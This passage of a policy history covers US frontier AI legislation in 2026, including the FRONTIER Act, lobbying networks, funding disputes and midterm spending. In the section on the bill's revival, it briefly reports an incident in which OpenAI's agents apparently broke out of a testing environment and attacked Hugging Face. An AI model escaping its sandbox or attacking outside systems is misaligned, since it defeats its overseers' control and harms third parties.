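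On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* to gather comments before introducing a bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the two sponsors stressed that policy on such an important technology had to be "written by both parties". The draft combined transparency rules and audits for frontier developers with sections on workforce training, AI literacy and international standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these provisions with existing state laws.

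The most controversial part was a three-year ban on certain state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported opposition from ARI and another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. He assumed the state laws and their likely successors were worth more than the federal duties that would replace them. That was plausible in June 2026, since California's law was already in force and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027.

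### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier provisions out of the larger draft and introduced them as a separate bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets up three tiers of developers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
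|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government; report risks from internal use |
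| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its safety framework, and a verifier would assess whether the framework was good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers. Developers would not need a licence to release models.

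A verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have two weeks to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the fixes were adequate. By the thirtieth day, the developer would have to send the government its own response and publish a redacted version of the original report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

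The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an AI system committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a system evading control. Unlike the Romney bill's tests, the definition covers loss of control, but it excludes gradual disempowerment because the harm must occur in a single incident.

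Verifiers would apply a cost-benefit test, judging a model's safeguards adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $30 billion in benefits and sees a 2 per cent chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. A safer model with few uses could fail. But nobody can reliably estimate a 2 per cent chance of an unprecedented disaster, and a verifier that put the chance at 7 per cent would expect $35 billion in damage and fail the same model. Many people would also reject a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe however useful the product was.

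The thresholds have gaps as well. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on development but sold nothing would escape both upper tiers, because each also has a revenue test. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the government would have to go back to Congress if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing, as CAIP had warned in 2023 they would.

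Most violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day each. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a small sum for a company with $1 billion to spend on AI. The bill partly makes up for this by letting the federal attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, ask courts to enforce the more important duties.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including its use inside the company, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only on a new finding, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would carry the harshest penalties, with fines of up to $10 million a day, or $450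 million for ignoring a provisional order for all 45 days. Wilful violations would be crimes.

This section would also make such orders the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies against improvised uses of other laws. But it could leave the government with less power than before if a court decided that the Defense Production Act or the emergency economic powers law no longer applied to such risks.

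### The FRONTIER Act and CAIP's 2025 draft

| | CAIP's 2025 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that spend at least $1 billion on training | Every developer above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for larger companies |
| Outside inspection | Private auditors check safeguards before deployment | Yearly audits; for the largest developers, licensed verifiers report at least every six months |
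| Federal permission | A permit before deployment | Large developers must register; no permit for a model |
| Federal office | A Frontier AI Administration that can reject an audit or demand more safeguards | A Commerce Department official who sets minimum requirements and licenses verifiers |
| Liability | Joint and several liability; lawsuits by groups with at least $1 billion in damage and by the federal government | No new right to sue developers; verifiers almost immune |
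| Chips and data centres | Sales reports, security standards and customer checks | No equivalent |
| Emergencies | Broad emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties | Temporary orders against a particular developer's models |

The two texts are most similar on audits and emergencies. Both rely on private inspectors because the government has few experts of its own, and both let a federal office set standards for the companies. The FRONTIER Act goes further by continuing inspections after deployment and covering models that a company uses only internally, where a system might first speed up AI research or escape control.

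CAIP's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ most in what happens when an inspector finds a serious but not imminent problem. Under CAIP's draft, the company could not have released the model until the federal office was satisfied. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could release it and argue about the repairs. The government could publicise the danger but could not issue an emergency order unless the catastrophe was present or impending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the bill, also notes that officials could see more problems than they could stop. Three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm, so officials would hear about many problems that were not serious enough for an order.

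The proposals differ even more on liability. Obernolte and Trahan left developers under ordinary state tort law but gave verifiers immunity, except when wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If a verifier deliberately approved a dangerous model that then destroyed $10 billion in property without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the verifier. Immunity would make the job more attractive, because no inspection firm could pay for a catastrophe, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to inspect carefully. The bill tries to replace that incentive with the threat of losing the licence, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government report on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

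The FRONTIER Act resembles CAIP's draft but may not be based on it. CAIP had been short of money for more than a year when the bill appeared, and others, including Hadfield and Clark in their plan for "regulatory markets", had proposed private inspectors as early as 2023.

The bill's wording suggests that it drew on state legislation. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows the one in California's SB 53 almost phrase by phrase, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The June draft also had SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The 72-hour deadline that replaced the 15-day one matches New York's RAISE Act. CAIP may still have influenced the bill by making congressional staff familiar with mandatory audits, but its meetings were private and Green-Lowe never named the offices that accepted its edits. The connection to California through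 Senator Wiener, whose earlier bill the CAIS Action Fund had co-sponsored, is much easier to document.

### The bill in December 2026

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees. The bill was still pending in September, with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors, Crowell & Moring reported. Unless enacted, it would expire when the Congress ended at the beginning of January.

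The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers starting in January. Trahan was already rewriting the bill for a Democratic Congress. The original would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The word "new" was confusing, because Trahan's office named California's existing law among the targets. On 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan released a summary of a version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws survive.

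Trahan also wanted wider incident reporting and new rules on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him. At a Washington conference on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group said the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum would not provide the national approach that many Republicans and technology companies most wanted from a federal law, because companies would still have to follow any state laws that went further.

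A Democratic majority could not make the bill law on its own. Lau and colleagues put the party at 259 or more of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him.

Even so, supporters of regulation had gained ground. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, was in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Scott Wiener had won a seat in the House, and more than two dozen representatives from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed in 2024, had lost his seat.

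Other members had proposed stronger measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed letting victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computers, and Trahan had a similar bill. Both liability proposals were narrower than CAIP's rules, but they dealt with a harm that had already happened.

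### Why interest fell and returned

Green-Lowe blamed the slow start on an unproductive Congress. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. The count looks broadly right, though the source is weak. An unproductive Congress explains why bills failed to pass but not why so few were about licensing, since a single senator can introduce a bill even when Congress passes very little. Hawley and Blumenthal waited two years to introduce their bill, which was milder than their framework.

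Industry opposition probably explains more of that retreat. In 2023 executives from OpenAI and Microsoft praised licensing in front of the two senators. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". After that, a senator who proposed licences could no longer say that the leading company wanted them. But the industry was better at stopping new federal rules than at removing state ones. In 2025 the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws that the industry had asked for.

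State legislatures pass far more laws than Congress does, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had failed up to June 2026, while modest bills that resembled existing industry practice had become law. If demanding bills also fail in legislatures that pass many laws, gridlock cannot fully explain why they fail in Congress.

Congress's interest in licensing first cooled before the change of administration. The Senate roadmap appeared in May 2024, and the House task force also completed its work before Trump took office. The new administration then made a licensing law less likely. On his first day, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required reports on very large training runs. A year later, the White House was still fighting a Republican's transparency bill in Utah.

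The timing of the revival best fits the capability jumps of 2026. The administration had asked Congress for a light national standard before anyone outside Anthropic could have reacted to Mythos, but an executive order on AI security and a draft with compulsory audits followed within about two months of the announcement. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, gave a further reason when she joined the FRONTIER Act in July. In a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". She was evidently referring to the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI later described in a technical report.

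That incident cannot have inspired the bill, because the June draft already contained most of the bill's main ideas. State laws had also given both sides a reason to negotiate, because companies wanted one set of rules and advocates could demand real duties in return. Mythos and the July attack made those duties easier for Republicans to support. They also gave members of Congress a better answer to Lieu's question about specific harm than any advocate could give him in 2024.

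## Attacks on the groups' funding and motives, and the money on the other side

Opponents of the new lobbying groups attacked their donors as well as their bills, asking who was paying to warn Congress about catastrophe and what those people stood to gain. In 2023, most of the groups' money came from one foundation and a few wealthy individuals. By the 2026 elections, AI companies' executives, employees and investors were spending tens of millions of dollars on both sides.

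### The Politico investigations

In October 2023 Politico described Open Philanthropy's fellowships and think-tank grants as a network that was steering Washington's attention towards distant dangers, possibly to the benefit of leading AI companies. A second Politico article, written by Bordelon in February 2024, covered CAIP and the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered lobbyists. It reported that critics saw their lobbying as a "well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition".

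Two of the critics in the first article, the researchers Raji and Venkatasubramanian, wanted Congress to deal with the harm existing systems do. Two others, Tim Stretton and David Skaggs, specialised in government ethics. Stretton worked on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics.

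### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Politico documented many connections between Open Philanthropy and the two companies:

- In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company.
- In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant.
- In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four board members.
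- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of her brother Dario, its chief executive.
- RAND's Jason Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, in September 2023.

At least two people connected to Open Philanthropy stood to gain if Anthropic prospered. Moskovitz was an investor, and Karnofsky, who still directed Open Philanthropy's AI strategy, was married to a co-founder with shares in the company. Neither the OpenAI grant nor Altman's investment in Moskovitz's company gave Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz shares in OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funders or their grantees. RAND called Matheny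 a "financially disinterested trustee".

Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into his philanthropic work. That answers the charge that he wanted to enrich himself, but his foundation would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. The promise did not cover Karnofsky's interest through his wife, and personal ties can affect judgement even when no money is at stake.

The claim about motive is still an inference. Politico had no evidence that anyone supported licensing to help Anthropic or OpenAI, and Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing. Whether licensing would entrench large companies doesn't depend on its supporters' motives.

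The charge fits CAIP even less well. CAIP acknowledged no money from Open Philanthropy, though it received some from a programme backed by Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic. A group trying to "head off regulation" would also be unlikely to publish a bill with four kinds of permit, strict liability and prison terms of up to 25 years, as CAIP did weeks after Borderlon's article.

### Privately paid staff in Congress

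Stretton argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects where the organisation paying them has policy interests. He described the Horizon fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That was imprecise, because Open Philanthropy was a foundation, not an AI company. However, the fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

Skaggs made a better comparison when he asked people to imagine that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, the best-known pro-Israel lobby, had an apparently separate foundation that paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. That would be a conflict of interest even if nobody profited. Politico established that Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to act on catastrophic risk and paid for staff in several of the offices deciding whether to do so.

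It could not establish that a fellow had changed a bill. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the senator's licensing plan. Senator Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Senator Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Photographs showed two fellows at the Senate's closed AI forum in September 2023.

Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs, but in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy described the people it would consider as sharing its concern with catastrophic risks. The same document said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the funder seems to have hoped for sympathetic applicants without insisting on them. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. He would not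 say how much it had spent on them after the first $3 million, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

Zwetsloot argued that congressional offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that fellowships filled the gap until they did. Even critics of the network agreed that Congress was short of technical staff. That shortage explains why offices accepted the fellows, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Skaggs's remedy was full disclosure of where the fellows came from, which would have required very little of Horizon.

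### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

Raji feared that talk of extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian called the scenarios "speculative science fiction". Borderlon's article added job losses and discrimination to the list of neglected problems. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund said that catastrophic risks were themselves neglected.

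Congress's later record does not support the strongest version of the charge. Congress passed no licensing law, and its 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent dealt with a harm that was already happening. In that year's fight over preemption, ARI worked alongside children's safety groups to protect state laws on discrimination and deepfakes as well as on frontier AI.

A weaker version of this criticism is harder to reject, because some of the limited time in the Senate's forums went to doomsday scenarios. Without those scenarios, Congress might have passed a law on algorithmic bias. But corporate opposition seems a likelier reason that it didn't. Companies lobbied against most new rules on AI, and their lobbyists far outnumbered the people warning about extinction.

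### What registration changed

Venkatasubramanian complained in 2023 that "it's all kind of hidden". Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, went further, accusing Open Philanthropy of "covertly wielding influence". That was an exaggeration, because Open Philanthropy published many of its grants and Politico had found fellows' placements on Horizon's own website. But no law required anyone to report the fellowships or think-tank grants as lobbying, so a journalist had to piece the network together.

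Once CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund registered to lobby, anyone could look up their lobbyists and quarterly spending, and Borderlon used the filings to report what each had spent in late 2023. Disclosure made the groups easier to attack, and the publicity may have made donors warier of paying for advocacy. Disclosure also helped the groups answer the charge that they were "well-funded", since readers could compare their spending with that of companies. But the filings did not name the groups' donors, so they did little to settle the dispute over motives.

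Lobbying registrations don't cover everything lobbyists do. Varun Krovi of the CAIS Action Fund told ABC News in 2024 that it was "incredibly powerful" to offer members of Congress technical answers without asking them to support or oppose a bill. A conversation about how AI works that doesn't mention legislation or policy may not count as a lobbying contact. Companies relied on the same method. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for a trade group whose members included Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, called educating Congress "the primary thing that we do".

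### The industry's counter-lobbying in 2024

In the spring of 2024, Politico reported on a loosely coordinated rival influence campaign led by IBM and Meta. It also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to humanity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

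Most of these participants had a direct financial interest in the outcome. Meta gave away its model weights, which a licensing agency might have forbidden. Nvidia sold chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer if the government restricted large training runs. Andreessen Horowitz invested in start-ups that might need a permit. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but anyone who distrusts Open Philanthropy because of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic has more reason to distrust these companies.

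The campaign seems to have had some effect. Jay Obernolte, then chair of the House task force on AI, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. In April he called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers. Obernolte has a degree in AI and may have reached this view independently. He held to it, and the FRONTIER Act he introduced in 2026 does not require a licence to release a model.

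The two sides' spending is hard to compare because lobbying reports do not divide it by issue. ARI reported $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024, and CAIP averaged about $80,000 a quarter. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter. That is more than 50 times as much as ARI and CAIP together. The companies' figure is older and also covers taxes, antitrust and other issues. Of the five, only Meta was named in the 2024 campaign. Even if only a tenth of the money concerned AI, the companies would have outspent the two groups by more than five to one.

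ABC News reported that 462 organisations lobbied on AI in 2024, almost the same number as the year before. Lawmakers and lobbyists judged the industry's efforts a success because no bill to regulate AI was moving. (The Associated Press, which wrote the story, disclosed that it received money for its AI coverage from the Omidyar Network, which also came to fund ARI.)

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

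In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, made a much broader accusation, writing on X that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried.

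Weiss-Blatt found that a few people supplied much of the money, which agrees with what is known about the groups in Washington. But her $1 billion figure covered efforts to study or reduce existential risk, and most research is not propaganda. By early 2026, CAIP and ARI together had reported a little over $3 million in lobbying, or about a third of 1 per cent of the $1 billion.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show what effect the donors had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which were not the billionaires' main concerns. If he is right, the donors'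 money had done little to make the public share their concerns.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential but posed unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them. 404 Media reported that Sacks had also accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California. Anthropic had opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws and supported California's SB 53.

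### Election committees on both sides

The contest had moved into elections by August 2025, when AI investors and executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group wanted light federal rules that would override state laws.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million in receipts by the end of 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $12.5 million each. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. The committee passed $10 million to its Democratic and Republican arms, Think Big and American Mission.

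The committee had claimed far more, telling NOTUS, a news site, that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. As late as November 2026, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on election filings, put the network's receipts at $80.8 million. The difference may be pledges or money given to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

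ARI's co-founder Brad Carson helped found a rival network, Public First. He leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values. The network's lead super PAC is small, with reported receipts of $4.9 million up to the end of June (Public First, 2026). According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, Dario Amodei gave $1 million of this and four other Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million.

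The network's two arms, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values, had raised about $29 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's pages on them. About $23 million of that came from the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to disclose its donors. The public can therefore trace the large gifts to Leading the Future's super PACs more easily than most of the money behind the candidates who wanted stricter rules.

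Anthropic, one of the nonprofit's donors, did announce its gifts. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said the nonprofit could not use either gift to influence an election, but Bloomberg Government's headline about the first gift was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The restriction has limited effect because a gift that pays for policy work can free other donations for campaigns.

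Citation Needed calls Anthropic the network's chief funder. Anthropic may well be the largest single donor, but it probably did not give most of the money. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The July gift would bring the total to at least $100 million, so Anthropic's share would be 40 per cent at most.

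These gifts changed the argument about motives. In 2023 critics suspected one network of serving both OpenAI and Anthropic, but in 2026 OpenAI's president was financing opponents of strict regulation while Anthropic was openly supporting an organisation that campaigned for it. ARI says it takes no money from industry, and it is legally separate from Public First. But Carson helped found both, so congressional offices that hear from ARI may reasonably connect it with a network that can spend millions for or against their member.

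Outside watchdogs disagreed about whether the two sides were equivalent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both as part of an industry buying influence, with more than $180 million in gifts to super PACs and nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. Demand Progress, a progressive group, tracked only Leading the Future. Its policy adviser Colin McGlynn told Cooper of the *American Prospect* that the network claimed to want a national framework but opposed every component of one.

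### The 2026 results

The most expensive contest was the June primary for a Democratic House seat in New York City. Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from official records that Bores accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

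Leading the Future lost support because of the victory. Brockman abandoned a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending. Both networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

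NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results for Congress and each network's total spending. The filings show lower totals because they count only independent expenditures, meaning spending on messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
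| Independent expenditures in filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million by its two party arms |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Its largest general-election expense was its support for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. It spent $5.2 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Public First supported Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, who both won House seats. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

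That gives his side too much credit. Democrats won across the country, and most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, but its figures combine AI money with the cryptocurrency industry's. Two-thirds of voters told exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger over data centres, which differs from fear of extinction and does not imply support for licences or audits.

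Donors to Leading the Future could not count on the winners it backed to share their views on AI regulation either. The group spent more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails.

But Leading the Future needs only 41 senators on its side to block a regulation bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that such a bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. The group still had just over $20 million to spend.

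## The dispute over paying for research or for advocacy

Green-Lowe thought billionaires were paying far too few people to warn Congress about AI, although outside critics complained that they were paying too many. In May and June 2025, as CAIP ran out of money, he wrote seven posts arguing that funders spent too much on research and too little on getting anyone in power to act on it. In his guide to the series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he blamed the funders' staff, who he thought had overly academic backgrounds and judged applications too informally.

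### Why funders began with research

Before 2023, many funders of AI policy work did not know what they wanted the government to do. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, published at Oxford in 2018, consisted largely of open questions about how the technology would develop, how states and companies would compete over it, and what good institutions would look like. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy saw no consensus on how to respond to AI, or even on whether speeding up its development would be good or bad. Without answers to such questions, a lobbyist has little to ask a senator for. One LessWrong user was unenthusiastic about effective altruists seeking positions of power because the user knew of no policies that seemed to help, and thought the people seeking power knew of none either but had not admitted it to themselves.

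Research also seemed safer than advocacy. Green-Lowe chose to lobby Congress partly because it very rarely repeals its laws, but that would also make a badly designed law hard to remove. CAIP dropped the computing threshold and permit panels of its 2024 draft after about a year. If Congress had passed that draft, the new agency could have raised the threshold, but only Congress could have replaced the panels.

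Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argued that a failed bill might do damage, because if California could not enact a fairly modest safety bill, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for one was weak. A forum commenter feared that advocacy encourages bad reasoning and that a public campaign would oversimplify a problem governments and researchers already knew about.

By April 2023 Muehlhauser was less uncertain. He wrote that "much has changed" and listed 12 policies that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome, including licences for frontier models, tracking of advanced chips, testing requirements, clearer liability for developers, and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. CAIP's model legislation contained versions of all five, so CAIP and Open Philanthropy's policy specialist had similar ideas about what a good law might contain,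 though Open Philanthropy later refused to fund CAIP. Green-Lowe complained that by 2025 it was no longer appropriate to be tentative about these policies.

*Advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's literature, covers the problem first, then the options, then proposals. That order fits the view that research should come before advocacy, but the proposals already included the use of existing laws, new institutions, and temporary or permanent pauses. Green-Lowe could fairly say that researchers had produced plenty of ideas to lobby for.

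### The case for advocacy

Green-Lowe thought technical safety research and AI policy needed different kinds of work. Engineers already want their systems to follow instructions reliably, so they will adopt a good safety technique once somebody discovers it. Companies have no such reason to welcome a law that delays their products. They get most of the benefit of an early release but share the danger with everyone else. He argued that more research on this incentive would not change it, but political pressure might.

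He summarised the argument as Q × P, where Q is the quality of an idea and P is the power of the people promoting it. A movement that scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 1 out of 10 for power gets 8 points. Perfecting its ideas would raise the total to 10, while doubling its power would raise it to 16. This is a good argument for advocacy as long as Q is positive. People who wanted research first worried that a proposal might make matters worse, in which case Q would be negative and more power would do more harm.

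Green-Lowe was confident that the best policies would help. He valued a life at $1 million, so a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths was worth $1 trillion:

0.001 × 10^9 × $10^6 = $10^12

He put the cost of CAIP's proposals at about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million a year for the government. On those figures, the law's benefits would far exceed its cost, but only if it reduced the danger. If it drove development to a less careful company and so raised the risk by 0.1 per cent, the same calculation would give a loss of $1 trillion. Green-Lowe answered some versions of this worry. For instance, he thought AI companies were bluffing when they threatened to leave the United States.

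Green-Lowe also calculated how little time a congressional aide could give to a proposal. An aide who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas has 500 hours for each. If technology includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if 25 groups have AI proposals, each group gets one hour. After interruptions, he expected each to get 20 or 30 minutes a year. A 70-page report is of little use to that aide unless somebody explains it to her in person.

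He thought most research was even further removed from Congress than this suggests. Suppose a researcher publishes a paper on why the government should monitor AI chips. Someone must turn the idea into a bill, an advocate must persuade a member to introduce it, and Congress must pass it before any company has to report a chip sale. A paper that only classifies the risks of AI is a step further away. He compared writing such a paper to preparing for a marathon by learning HTML, in order to choose a better web browser for reading reviews of running shoes.

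In the fifth post, dated 29 May 2025 on LessWrong's *AI Governance* index page, Green-Lowe listed 11 "orphaned" policies that nobody was drafting or promoting. A reader replied that a field ought to propose many more policies than it drafts, because a few will be far better than the rest and some that look promising will turn out to be impractical or harmful. Green-Lowe answered this kind of objection by arguing that a bill's passage depends more on news and political strength than on small differences in quality, so advocates should attempt many reasonable bills rather than wait for a perfect one.

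He thought advocates had little time to wait. Even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not produce working regulations until October 2027, because Congress has to pass it and an agency then has to hire staff and write rules. If advocates first needed three years to build that support, the rules would arrive in 2030. He also doubted that waiting would reduce opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, enough to notice an AI safety bill whenever it appeared.

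A commenter who had worked in government relations thought the figure of 299 exaggerated the imbalance. Lobbyists at those companies also work on antitrust, privacy and other subjects, and in 2024 several from one firm represented both OpenAI and the CAIS Action Fund. Green-Lowe answered that he had only meant to show that a bill could not pass unnoticed. He still thought the industry's total budget for influencing Washington was much larger than the safety movement's.

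### Was spring 2023 a lost opportunity?

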